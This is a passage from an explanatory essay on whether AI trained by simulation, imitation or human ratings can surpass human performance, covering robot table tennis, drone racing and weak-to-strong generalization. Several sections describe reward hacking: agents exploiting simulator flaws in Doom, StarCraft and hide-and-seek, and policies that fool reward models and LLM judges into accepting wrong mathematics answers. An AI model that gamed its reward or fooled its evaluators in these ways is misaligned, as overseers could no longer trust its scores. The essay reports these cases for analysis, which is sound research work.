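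A second problem is that even a simulator that is right on average tends to overrate the policy that scores highest, and the overestimate grows as more policies are compared. Suppose 100 policies all have a real value of 50, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount, typically about 3. The highest-scoring policy will score about 57 or 58. With a million such policies, it will score about 65. Its real value is still 50, because the learner has mainly selected for the simulator's errors.

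Dharna and colleagues describe a clear case from the video game Doom. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to predict what would happen next in the game, then used only its predictions to train an agent to dodge fireballs. In early experiments the agent instead found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and could even make fireballs disappear as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy usually fails in the real game because it visits situations far from the data the simulator learned from.

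*World Models* describes an agent that survived for nearly the maximum 2,100 time steps in a learned simulator of Doom but for fewer than 200 in the game itself, about as long as an agent that moved at random. Making the simulator's predictions more random made them harder to exploit. An agent trained that way lasted about 900 steps in the simulator and about 1,100 in the real game.

Hand-written simulators have the same problem. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in which agents learned to fight small battles in StarCraft II. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought training was going to plan. When they watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the learned policy controlled them. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over the fighting. In a hide-and-seek game at OpenAI, agents could apply force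 to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto boxes and "surf" them to the hiders' shelter.

### Closing the gap

The simplest remedy is *domain randomisation*, in which engineers train a policy across many versions of a simulator, with different friction, masses, delays and other properties. A policy that has to work in all of them can't depend on the errors of any one, and the real world may be close enough to one of the versions for the policy to work there too.

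OpenAI used this method for the robot hand that Lee cites. Its *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a training program that widened the range of simulated conditions whenever the policy did well. The policy had a memory, so it could adjust to the particular hand and cube as it worked. Training amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand also coped, to some extent, with conditions that nobody had simulated, such as wearing a rubber glove or having two fingers tied together.

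The robot was far below human level, which here would mean solving the cube with one hand as quickly and reliably as practised people do. It took minutes, and it succeeded in 20% of attempts from the hardest scrambles and 60% from easier ones. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, so the network learned only to handle the cube.

Experiments in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), a Cambridge doctoral thesis, suggest that randomisation works best when the test conditions fall within the training range. Jeen trained policies on data from simulated walking robots whose mass and damping were either half or one and a half times the usual values. When tested at the usual values, which lie between the two, policies without memory did as well on two of three robots as a policy trained under the test conditions. At double the usual values, outside the training range,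 they fell short on all three. Adding memory closed the gap on two of them.

So memory can extend what randomisation achieves, but engineers still choose what to vary, and every version of the simulator would lack the unforeseen failures in Lee's rocket example. The rubber glove shows that a policy can sometimes handle something the simulator didn't include, but dropping a cube is much less serious than losing a rocket.

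Another remedy is to correct the simulator with real data. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, did this for Swift, a small racing drone. The team first trained a policy in an ordinary simulator and flew it on the real track. They fitted models to the differences between simulation and reality in how the drone moved and how well it estimated its position. They then added these corrections to the simulator and trained the policy further.

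The human benchmark was three champion pilots, including a former world champion, who had a week to practise on the track. Swift outperformed them on that track, winning 15 of 25 races and setting the fastest time by half a second. The result is narrow because Swift had trained for one course under steady conditions. It also had not learned to recover from a crash, as human pilots could if their drone survived.

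*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), by Jonas Degrave and colleagues, describes a policy that controlled a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped nuclear fusion vessel that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The policy set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It learned in a simulator built from known physics. The team varied the quantities they were unsure of and discouraged the learner from entering conditions that the simulator modelled poorly. The policy then worked on a real tokamak in Switzerland without further training, and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

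No person could steer a plasma by hand at that speed, so the comparison is with control systems that engineers design rather than with human performance. Jeen counts the work among results that were more precise than human-engineered solutions.

### Robot table tennis

The most recent progress has come in table tennis, where a robot faces an opponent who is trying to beat it. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot beat beginners but lost every match against advanced players. Sony AI's robot, Ace, has since reached professional level.

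AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players under official rules. According to Popular Science's *Table tennis robot defeats some of world’s best players*, the elite players had over ten years' experience and trained an average of 20 hours a week. Ace lost both of its matches against professionals, though it won one game.

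Those matches took place in April 2025. A year later, Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reported results against eight professionals, all of whom were playing Ace for the first time:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 75%, then 100% |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% |
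| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% |

These are the company's own figures, each from a handful of matches at most, and five of the nine sessions had no external umpires. Kihara's session did have them, though, and she was ranked 26th in the world at the time. Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, whose serves and power might break through its defence. Ace has therefore surpassed many professionals but not the best players.

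The players' unfamiliarity with Ace may have helped it. Hirano said she normally reads an opponent's emotions and expectations, and couldn't with a robot. Someone with months to look for its weaknesses might do better, as the attackers of KataGo did. Ace also has advantages that have little to do with its policy, including nine cameras around the table and three other systems that measure the ball's spin.

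Sony AI combined several remedies to improve Ace. Ace's simulator uses equations for the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket, plus learned models that correct the equations' errors. The team refitted both with data from the matches. The first version of Ace had practised its serves in simulation with a single toss of the ball, and many serves that worked there failed on the real table. The team then used a range of tosses in simulation, which greatly reduced the number of serves they had to discard.

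Some of the difference came from larger neural networks, stronger motors and faster ball detection, but Sony AI doesn't report how much each change contributed.

Sony AI couldn't produce human opponents from equations, so the team added shots from real matches to Ace's training. The company says that the robot also has to play progressively stronger opponents to learn how they play. That supports Lee's point that some data has to come from the world. But Ace didn't need a model of a professional's mind, because nearly everything it needs to know about an opponent to return a ball is in the ball's speed, direction and spin, which cameras can record.

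A learner that plays against itself can supply some of this variety. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulated humanoid on balls launched in prescribed ways. They then compared more of this training with rallies against a copy of the robot. For the same amount of additional training, the rallies produced more accurate and reliable returns, because they exposed the robot to the balls that its own play led to.

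Dong and colleagues next kept the robot's physical skills fixed and used self-play to teach it only where to aim. In simulation, the learned strategy won 73% of points against an opponent that had the same physical skills but always aimed away from the other player. The real humanoid can play complete 11-point games against a recreational player, a far lower standard than Ace's. A strategy that works against a copy of the robot may work less well against a person, who moves differently and may notice the pattern.

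### Can a simulator learned from data do the same?

In these successes, engineers knew most of the relevant physics and used data to fill in the rest. For a central heating system, let alone a company, there may be no good equations to start from. One could instead train a model on records of how the system behaved and use the model as the simulator, as Ha and Schmidhuber did for Doom.

Jeen argues that this won't by itself produce the kind of results that perfect simulators did. By "perfect" he means, loosely, that the simulated data is indistinguishable in practice from real data. He reasons that reinforcement learning can need billions of steps of practice on hard problems. No one can collect that much experience in the physical world, so it has to come from a simulator, and a perfect one is too expensive to build for most real problems.

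A learned simulator will be wrong for two reasons. A finite set of records can't cover everything that might happen in a complex task, so the model has to guess the rest. Even with complete data, a model of limited size would only be an approximation. Jeen adds that small errors can make ordinary reinforcement learning fail, since it adapts closely to the quirks of its training environment and exploits the environment's weaknesses. Unlearning that behavior in the real world may take millions of further steps, if it is possible at all.

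The first half of the argument is hard to dispute, but a simulator can be wrong in places and still be useful. Jeen overstates the case when he writes that every successful application of reinforcement learning relied on a perfect simulator, since Swift and Ace both learned in simulators that needed correcting, and Swift beat champions. His conclusion about "naively" training conventional learners in learned simulators is more careful. The Doom agent is a good example of what can go wrong with that approach.

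His own work on buildings gives some reason for optimism. He tested PEARL, a controller that learns a model of a building and plans with it, on simulated buildings. It had only three hours to collect data before it took over the heating and cooling. In one of the three buildings, PEARL cut annual emissions by 31% compared with a rule-based controller and came within 3% of a controller that had trained in the simulator beforehand, even though its model's predictions became noticeably better than random only with 72 hours of initial data. In the other two buildings, the rule-based controller produced lower emissions than PEARL.

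Buildings tolerate small errors, because a room that gets slightly too warm can cool down again. Jeen doesn't expect three hours of data to be enough for more complicated systems.

He leaves open whether learned simulators will become good enough for most tasks. He draws on work by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who suggest that large neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, policies trained in simulators built on such networks might transfer to the real world without special treatment. The evidence is that the networks' internal representations are becoming more alike, which doesn't show that they can predict the results of actions nobody has tried.

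Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton take the opposing view that the world will always be too big to simulate fully. More computing power makes better simulators possible, but it also makes the world more complicated, partly because other agents use it too. For example, a program can simulate a game of Go against a beginner using nearly random moves for the opponent, but to simulate a game against AlphaZero, it needs something that plays like AlphaZero.

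## Learning by copying people

Engineers who can't simulate people often have records of what people did. Sales teams keep transcripts of their calls, hospitals keep scans with doctors' notes, and websites hold vast amounts of ordinary writing. According to premise 2, a learner that copies such records stays near human level. How these learners train gives good reason to expect this, although copying removes some human errors and keeps others.

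### What the training rewards

The data for imitation learning can be a set of pairs, as the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes them, each made up of a situation and what a person (the "expert") did in it. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. If people choose action a with probability h(a) and the model gives it probability q(a), the average penalty is

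L(q) = −Σ h(a) log q(a).

This quantity, the *cross-entropy*, is smallest when q equals h, which means that the model makes each choice exactly as often as people do.

Suppose that in a chess position 60% of players find the right move, 30% make the same blunder and 10% play something else. A model that plays each move with exactly those probabilities has an average penalty of about 0.90. A model that plays the right move 98% of the time and each alternative 1% of the time is a much better player, but its average penalty is about 1.85, so further training on the players' moves would make it blunder more often.

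AlphaGo Zero's training formula includes the same expression, but its target probabilities came from search. In imitation learning the target is whatever people played.

### Small errors compound

The penalty treats each situation separately, but in most tasks an action affects which situation comes next. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a learner departs from its teacher's behaviour with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the teacher would have reached. After its first mistake it may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, like a car that has drifted onto the verge when every recorded driver stayed in the lane. In the worst case it then makes a mistake at every remaining step. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most

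εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε ≈ εT²/2,

which researchers usually round up to εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the rounded bound εT² is 100 mistakes in 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing. The unrounded sum gives about 50. An exact calculation for this worst case gives 37, because a learner can make its first mistake only once. A learner that looks 99% accurate on recorded data could therefore make mistakes in more than a third of the steps.

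A year later Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the teacher records what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the learner also trains on those corrections. If each mistake does little harm before the learner recovers, the total error grows as εT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. In the example, that is one mistake in 100 steps.

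Later work showed that plain copying often works better than the quadratic bound suggests. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra pointed out in 2024 that a learner using the same network at every step gets T examples from each demonstration, so its error per step can shrink as tasks get longer. If ε falls in proportion to 1/T, εT² grows only as T. They also showed that when the total reward is capped, as in a game that is either won or lost, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with T under suitable conditions.

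All these results concern how far a learner falls short of its teacher. A learner with ε = 0 would perform exactly as well as the teacher.

### Networks with human habits

The AlphaGo Zero team compared a network trained to predict professionals' moves with one trained to win through self-play. The human-trained network predicted about 54% of professionals' moves, against about 49% for the self-play network after three days. But the self-play program became the stronger player within the first 24 hours of training, and its network also became better at predicting which professional would win a game. A network that is better at predicting people's moves is therefore not necessarily better at winning.

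Human-level play can also be the aim. In 2020, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues built Maia, a family of nine chess programs. Each learned from the games of players in a narrow rating band, and the bands ranged from about 1100 (a casual player) to about 1900 (a strong club player). Each program predicted people's moves correctly about half the time and did best on players rated near those it had learned from. Stockfish plays far better chess but predicts people's moves less well, because predicting a weak player's moves requires predicting blunders too.

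In medicine, Google announced a model in 2016 that looked for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye, in photographs of the retina. It learned from about 128,000 photographs, each graded by between three and seven doctors from a panel of 54. Its verdicts matched the doctors' majority opinion about as well as individual ophthalmologists' verdicts did. Since the labels were opinions, training rewarded the model for agreeing with the doctors, whether or not they were right. (A model trained on what later happened to the patients would have had a different target.)

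### When errors cancel

Google had several doctors grade each photograph because a group is often more accurate than its members. Take 11 judges who are each right 70% of the time and whose errors are independent. The chance that at least six are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), summed from k = 6 to 11,

or about 92%. (C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 11 judges.) A model that learned to give the majority's answer would be much more accurate than any of the judges it had copied.

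The result is different if the judges share some errors. Suppose all 11 have the same misconception about a fifth of the questions, and each answers the rest correctly 87.5% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is wrong on that entire fifth and right on almost all of the other questions. Its accuracy is therefore just under 80%, and adding more judges with the same misconception could not raise it above 80%.

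Google's researchers found shared errors of this kind in the doctors' readings of the retina photographs. They had specialists discuss the cases until the group agreed, and found that the most common error in the doctors' majority verdicts was missing microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

A model trained on many people's choices can follow the majority without anyone holding a vote. It gives each possible action a probability, and its user decides how to pick an action from them. Sampling from the probabilities unchanged, at a *temperature* of 1, reproduces the mix of human choices. A lower temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them to add up to 1. In the chess position above, the blunder's probability falls from 30% to about 20% at τ = 0.5. Close to τ = 0, the model almost always plays the most popular move, which is the right one in this position.

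*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model that copies experts perfectly can beat all of them at a low temperature, provided that their most popular choice is good enough. At temperature 1, if all the experts face the same situations equally often, the model scores the average of their scores, so it can't beat the best expert.

Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free chess website, leaving out games by players rated above a cut-off. The models saw only the written moves and the result, and had to infer the rules from them. The researchers then measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish at low settings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1450 to 1500, higher than any player they had learned from.

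The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and different players blunder at different points. Maia's weakest version seems to benefit in the same way, since its own rating on Lichess has been well above 1100.

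However, a model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random mistakes account for the difference between 1000-rated and 1500-rated players, but not for the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. The moves played in common positions also varied less in the 1500 data, so there was less for a vote to correct.

A rating of 1500 is roughly average on Lichess, so the experiment produced average play from weak play. The researchers say it offers no evidence that a model could find solutions that are beyond a human expert.

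In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test with invented facts that couldn't have appeared in the model's earlier training. They created simulated experts who held a mixture of true and false beliefs about fictional people and places, then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The true answer can be the most common one even when few experts know it, because the false answers are spread over many alternatives. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

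### Combining what different people know

Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a model may still learn the right answer from the few who know better. This works if people write mainly about what they know. In another experiment by Abreu and colleagues, each simulated expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular subjects. With enough experts who kept to those subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, but it fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

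*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) had already listed these two effects, under the names noise and specialization, among five ways an imitator can surpass the people it copies. In one example, a model learns to spot tumours from scans labelled by several radiologists, with a children's specialist labelling the children's scans and a vet labelling the animals'. The model could then outperform any one of them across the whole collection.

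Specialization can also reduce accuracy. People who write about astrology mostly believe in it, and when Cunningham asked GPT-4 in 2023 for characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts. Conspiracy theories pose the same problem, because the people who write most about them may be the least accurate.

His third mechanism is interpolation, or combining facts that different people know. For example, one person may know who wrote a novel and another where its author was born, so neither can say where the novel's author was born. Abreu and colleagues tested a larger model on questions where no single expert knew both facts. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a method that relied on simple patterns in the data. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. The test was favourable because the experts made no mistakes about individual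 facts.

The fourth mechanism depends on *priors*, the assumptions that a learner uses to go beyond its data. Suppose a language model trains on centuries of astronomical observations containing a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. Cunningham suggests that if asked where Venus will be on a certain date, the model might give an astronomer's answer, mistakes included. But if the prompt is the beginning of an observation record for that date, the model might use the cycle and give a better answer. He knew of no clear case of a language model doing this. The idea is still important because human writing contains measurements of the world as well as opinions about it, and a model that learns to copy astronomers' measurements is also learning about the planets.

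The fifth is tacit knowledge. Someone may recognise a persuasive advert without being able to write one or explain what makes it work. A program that has learned to predict her judgements could try thousands of adverts and keep the one it predicts she would rate highest. By copying her judgements, the program can find adverts she might never have thought of, but errors in its predictions can also lead it to choose a bad one.

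Cunningham argues that noise and specialization can easily be enough for a model to beat the average person, the average of everyone's answers and even the best single person. A model needs one of the other three mechanisms to beat whichever person is best on each question. In 2023 he couldn't think of a question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could. Newer models are a poor test of his list because many have also trained by reinforcement learning with verifiers, and any success might come from that training instead.

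### Students that outdo their supervisors

A model may also know more than the people who label its data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether such a model would copy its supervisor's errors. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise superhuman systems. Since no such systems were available, they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman student.

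The small model first learned a task from correct labels, then labelled new examples, making some errors. The large model trained on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the large model trained on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

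Across 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and students recovered almost nothing when the supervisor was very weak. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

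The student does better than its labels because it already learned a great deal in earlier training, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy can learn from a supervisor with 70% and reach 75%, because each is right about things the other gets wrong. In the simple mathematical models of *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and draw on its own earlier training for harder ones.

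The students did copy some errors, though. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. When the performance gap between the two models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, ordinary training would make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. However, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones.

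According to *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), a student model can correct a wrong label when the example has many neighbours with correct labels. If doctors miss one tumour but correctly label many similar ones, the model is likely to correct the odd label. If they miss every tumour of a certain type, the neighbouring labels are wrong too, and nothing in the data reveals the error.

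It also matters whether the student can represent the supervisors' errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example of two groups of supervisors with the same average squared error, 5. A student's error is 3 after learning from one group and 6 after learning from the other. The difference depends on whether the supervisors' largest errors follow a pattern that the student can represent. Suppose doctors miss more tumours late in the day. A model that sees only the scans can't tell which labels came from tired doctors, so it learns something between their tired and alert judgements. If the data also include the time of day, the model can learn to miss tumours late in the day.

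A short piece of algebra from the same work shows why comparing supervisors can't expose an error they all share. Let f be the truth and e_j the error of supervisor j, so that her answers are g_j = f + e_j. Now suppose instead that the truth is f + h and each supervisor's error is e_j − h. Her answers are

(f + h) + (e_j − h) = f + e_j,

exactly as before. Their disagreements are also unchanged, so no quantity of their answers can show which of the two cases is real. Some correct labels from another source can, and Li and Cai find that a student choosing among a few supervisors may not need many. Their proofs cover a simple class of learners, but the algebra doesn't depend on the learner.

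Systematic errors are common in practice. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that both the supervisor and the unlabelled data often carry biases, for example from how the data were collected. It proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns against training too long on weak labels. Such methods help, but *Trust Functions* (2026), which tries to learn when to trust a weak teacher, notes that earlier research left a persistent gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on correct ones.

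These experiments are limited evidence against premise 2. They show that a model can outdo the supervisor whose labels it copies, but GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks better than the small supervisor, so it may have been returning to human level rather than passing it. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also warn that future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make those mistakes easier to copy than the small model's were.

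### Predicting the next word

Language models have surpassed people at predicting what people write. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to read passages from the web and guess each next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text. A model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 was also more accurate than every participant.

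Practice made little difference. Seven people made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26% and 32%. People may have been at a disadvantage because they were not used to the way tokens divide words, and the gap was considerably smaller when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words. The participants were also lab staff, advisers and members of a Facebook group rather than top players of the game. Still, the researchers think it very unlikely that even the best people could beat much larger models.

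This result is a problem for the simulator argument, which relies on the unstated premise that only a simulator can provide objective signals in quantity. Next-word prediction has an objective signal, because the writer used one particular word and nobody's opinion of the guess affects the score. Existing text supplies billions of these signals without a simulator, so the premise is false for at least one task that depends on human behaviour.

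A model that predicts text better than people do may still write worse. GPT-2 predicted text better than people, yet people wrote more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a good predictor has to allow for everything the author might plausibly write next, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that good predictors may still be poor at planning, and that their advantage in prediction may come partly from storing more general knowledge than a person can.

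Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting internet text can require more than human intelligence. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote "8,633, 89, 97" could have started with 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that predicts the text from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it, which is harder, and with large enough primes no person could do it. Similarly, a scientist can read the result of an experiment off an instrument, but a model has to predict it from the description of the method.

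The next-token prediction objective sets no upper limit on what a model could usefully know, but training won't necessarily teach the model everything that would help. A model that can't factor large numbers can spread its probability over plausible primes, incur a higher loss on those few tokens and still predict the rest of the web well. Even a model that could factor them would have been trained to include a schoolchild's mistakes when continuing a schoolchild's arithmetic homework.

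### What copying leaves in place

A model that copies many people can avoid mistakes that vary from person to person, fill gaps in one person's knowledge with what others know, and correct an occasional wrong label when similar examples have the right one. Such a model could outperform every individual it learned from, so premise 2 is too strong if "human level" means the level of the best individual. The premise is more defensible if "human level" refers to what people collectively know.

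Errors that nearly everyone makes are much harder to remove, especially if they follow a pattern that is easy to learn. For example, a model trained to copy expert backgammon games from the 1980s would have learned the habit of slotting, which TD-Gammon's rollouts later overturned. Lowering the temperature would have made it slot every time, and training it on specialists would hardly have helped, since almost all of them slotted too. The game records may also have included who won, but a model trained only to match the experts' moves would not have used that information.

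## Learning from human ratings and hand-written rewards

Unlike a learner that copies people, one trained on their ratings can try something nobody has demonstrated, and if the raters like it, training makes it more common. But the backgammon experts of the 1980s would probably have given low ratings to a program that didn't slot, so a program trained on their ratings would have learned the same habit as one trained on their games.

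### Silver and Sutton's ceiling

David Silver and Richard Sutton generalize this problem in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They describe an expert who rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, and they call this kind of early rating *prejudgement*. Her rating depends on what she expects to happen. If she undervalues a piece of advice, it earns a low reward, and training makes the assistant less likely to give it, however well it would have worked. Silver and Sutton conclude that prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

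They count a person's report that a cake was tasty as a good reward, because the person has eaten the cake and the report measures what the recipe led to. They object to an expert marking the recipe without tasting the cake, and propose taking rewards from what happens in the world instead. They suggest that an agent trained a thousand years ago to match expert answers might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and would have needed experiments to get further. Fortune (2026) reported that Silver, who wants AI systems to "discover new things that humans don't know", has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence.

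The argument is sound for a strategy that every rater undervalues, but it doesn't support Silver and Sutton's stronger conclusion that agents trained this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". A mathematician may recognise a correct proof of a theorem she had failed to prove herself, and a rater who runs a program before marking it isn't prejudging it. The agents are limited by the best work that raters can recognise, which may be well above the best they can produce. That limit depends on what kind of mistakes raters make and how much easier they find judging work than doing it.

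### Random mistakes and shared ones

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question, and their true quality is normally distributed. A perfect judge who picks the best answer will get one that is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

Now take a judge whose scores equal the true quality plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The scores are more spread out than the quality, with a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.41, so the top score averages about 3.5. Some of that is luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for separating the two when quality and error are independent, normally distributed and average zero:

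expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Here the two variances are equal, so half of the top score is real, and the noisy judge gains about 1.8 standard deviations.

Using more answers or more judges can offset the noise. The same judge would gain 2.5 by picking from about 3,000 answers instead of 100. Averaging the scores of four such judges would halve the typical error and raise the gain from 100 answers to about 2.2.

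As with the 11 judges who had the same misconception, averaging doesn't remove a shared mistake. When scores and quality are normally distributed, picking the top-scoring of 100 answers improves quality by about 2.5 standard deviations times the correlation between score and quality. Random error only moves that correlation towards zero, but a shared bias can make it negative. Suppose more confident answers are usually worse, and raters like confidence so much that the correlation between their scores and true quality is −0.2. The top-scoring of 100 answers is then about 0.5 standard deviations worse than one picked at random. With 10,000 answers, the gap grows to about 0.8.

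Some shared errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge who gives every answer two extra points still picks the same one. The damage depends on which answers the error favours.

Silver and Sutton's ceiling therefore applies only when raters share the same error. If raters only occasionally undervalue a good strategy, its average rating is still high, and the learner will find it given enough ratings. But if AlphaGo had learned from professionals' ratings of each move, asking more professionals would probably have taught it more firmly to avoid move 37.

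### Reward models and over-optimisation

Training a language model can take far more ratings than people can supply, so developers often train a *reward model* on a limited number of human ratings and let it score everything else. Typically, raters see two answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

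matches the raters' choices as well as possible. A lead of one point means that raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%.

The reward model adds its own errors to the raters' errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy trained against such a model can earn reward by apologising.

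Gao and colleagues measured how much harm such errors do. They needed a cheap source of "true" scores, so they let a large reward model stand in for human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The team then optimised policies against the smaller models. At first the true score rose along with the smaller model's score. Later it fell, although the smaller model's score was still going up. This is *over-optimisation*. For picking the best of n answers, the true score closely followed the curve

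R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the policy from where it started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is about 1.9 for the best of 100 answers and 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The constant α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking from about 1,400 answers gives the best result, and picking from more gives a worse one. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using batches of up to 1,000 answers, and its predictions were then accurate for batches of up to 60,000.

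The fall can't come from independent, normally distributed noise, because under the rule above a higher score always means higher expected quality. Either the noise took some other form or the errors favoured particular kinds of answer. Larger reward models trained on more data reduced the problem. The experiment doesn't measure mistakes that human raters share, because it treats the stand-in rater's opinion as the truth.

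Random mistakes in the ratings may matter less than one might fear. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar set-up with up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best true score a policy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The pattern held even when random error reversed about a third of the labels. They also derived the same law from a simple model of picking the best of many normally distributed options using noisy comparisons. Under the law's simplest form, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the gain by only about 40%.

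Developers can also collect new ratings of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the judge, and the same pattern appears. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. Claude's grades may be wrong too, but if it were merely too strict, its scores would be lower by a constant amount throughout and would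 still have kept rising.

Yang and colleagues partly remedied this by randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. In a similar experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when they left out about half of the criteria and 21.5 points when they used them all.

In mathematics, researchers can compare a judge's verdicts with the correct answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems using judges that saw the solution but not the correct answer. With one weak judge, the share of answers accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. A larger judge from the same family was harder to fool, and accuracy ended where it had started. But it still accepted a solution that was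 right until the last line, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

The training method doesn't explain all of this. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger of the two models improved by about five percentage points. The smaller one, which produced the 9% result, showed no clear improvement, but its accuracy didn't collapse either.

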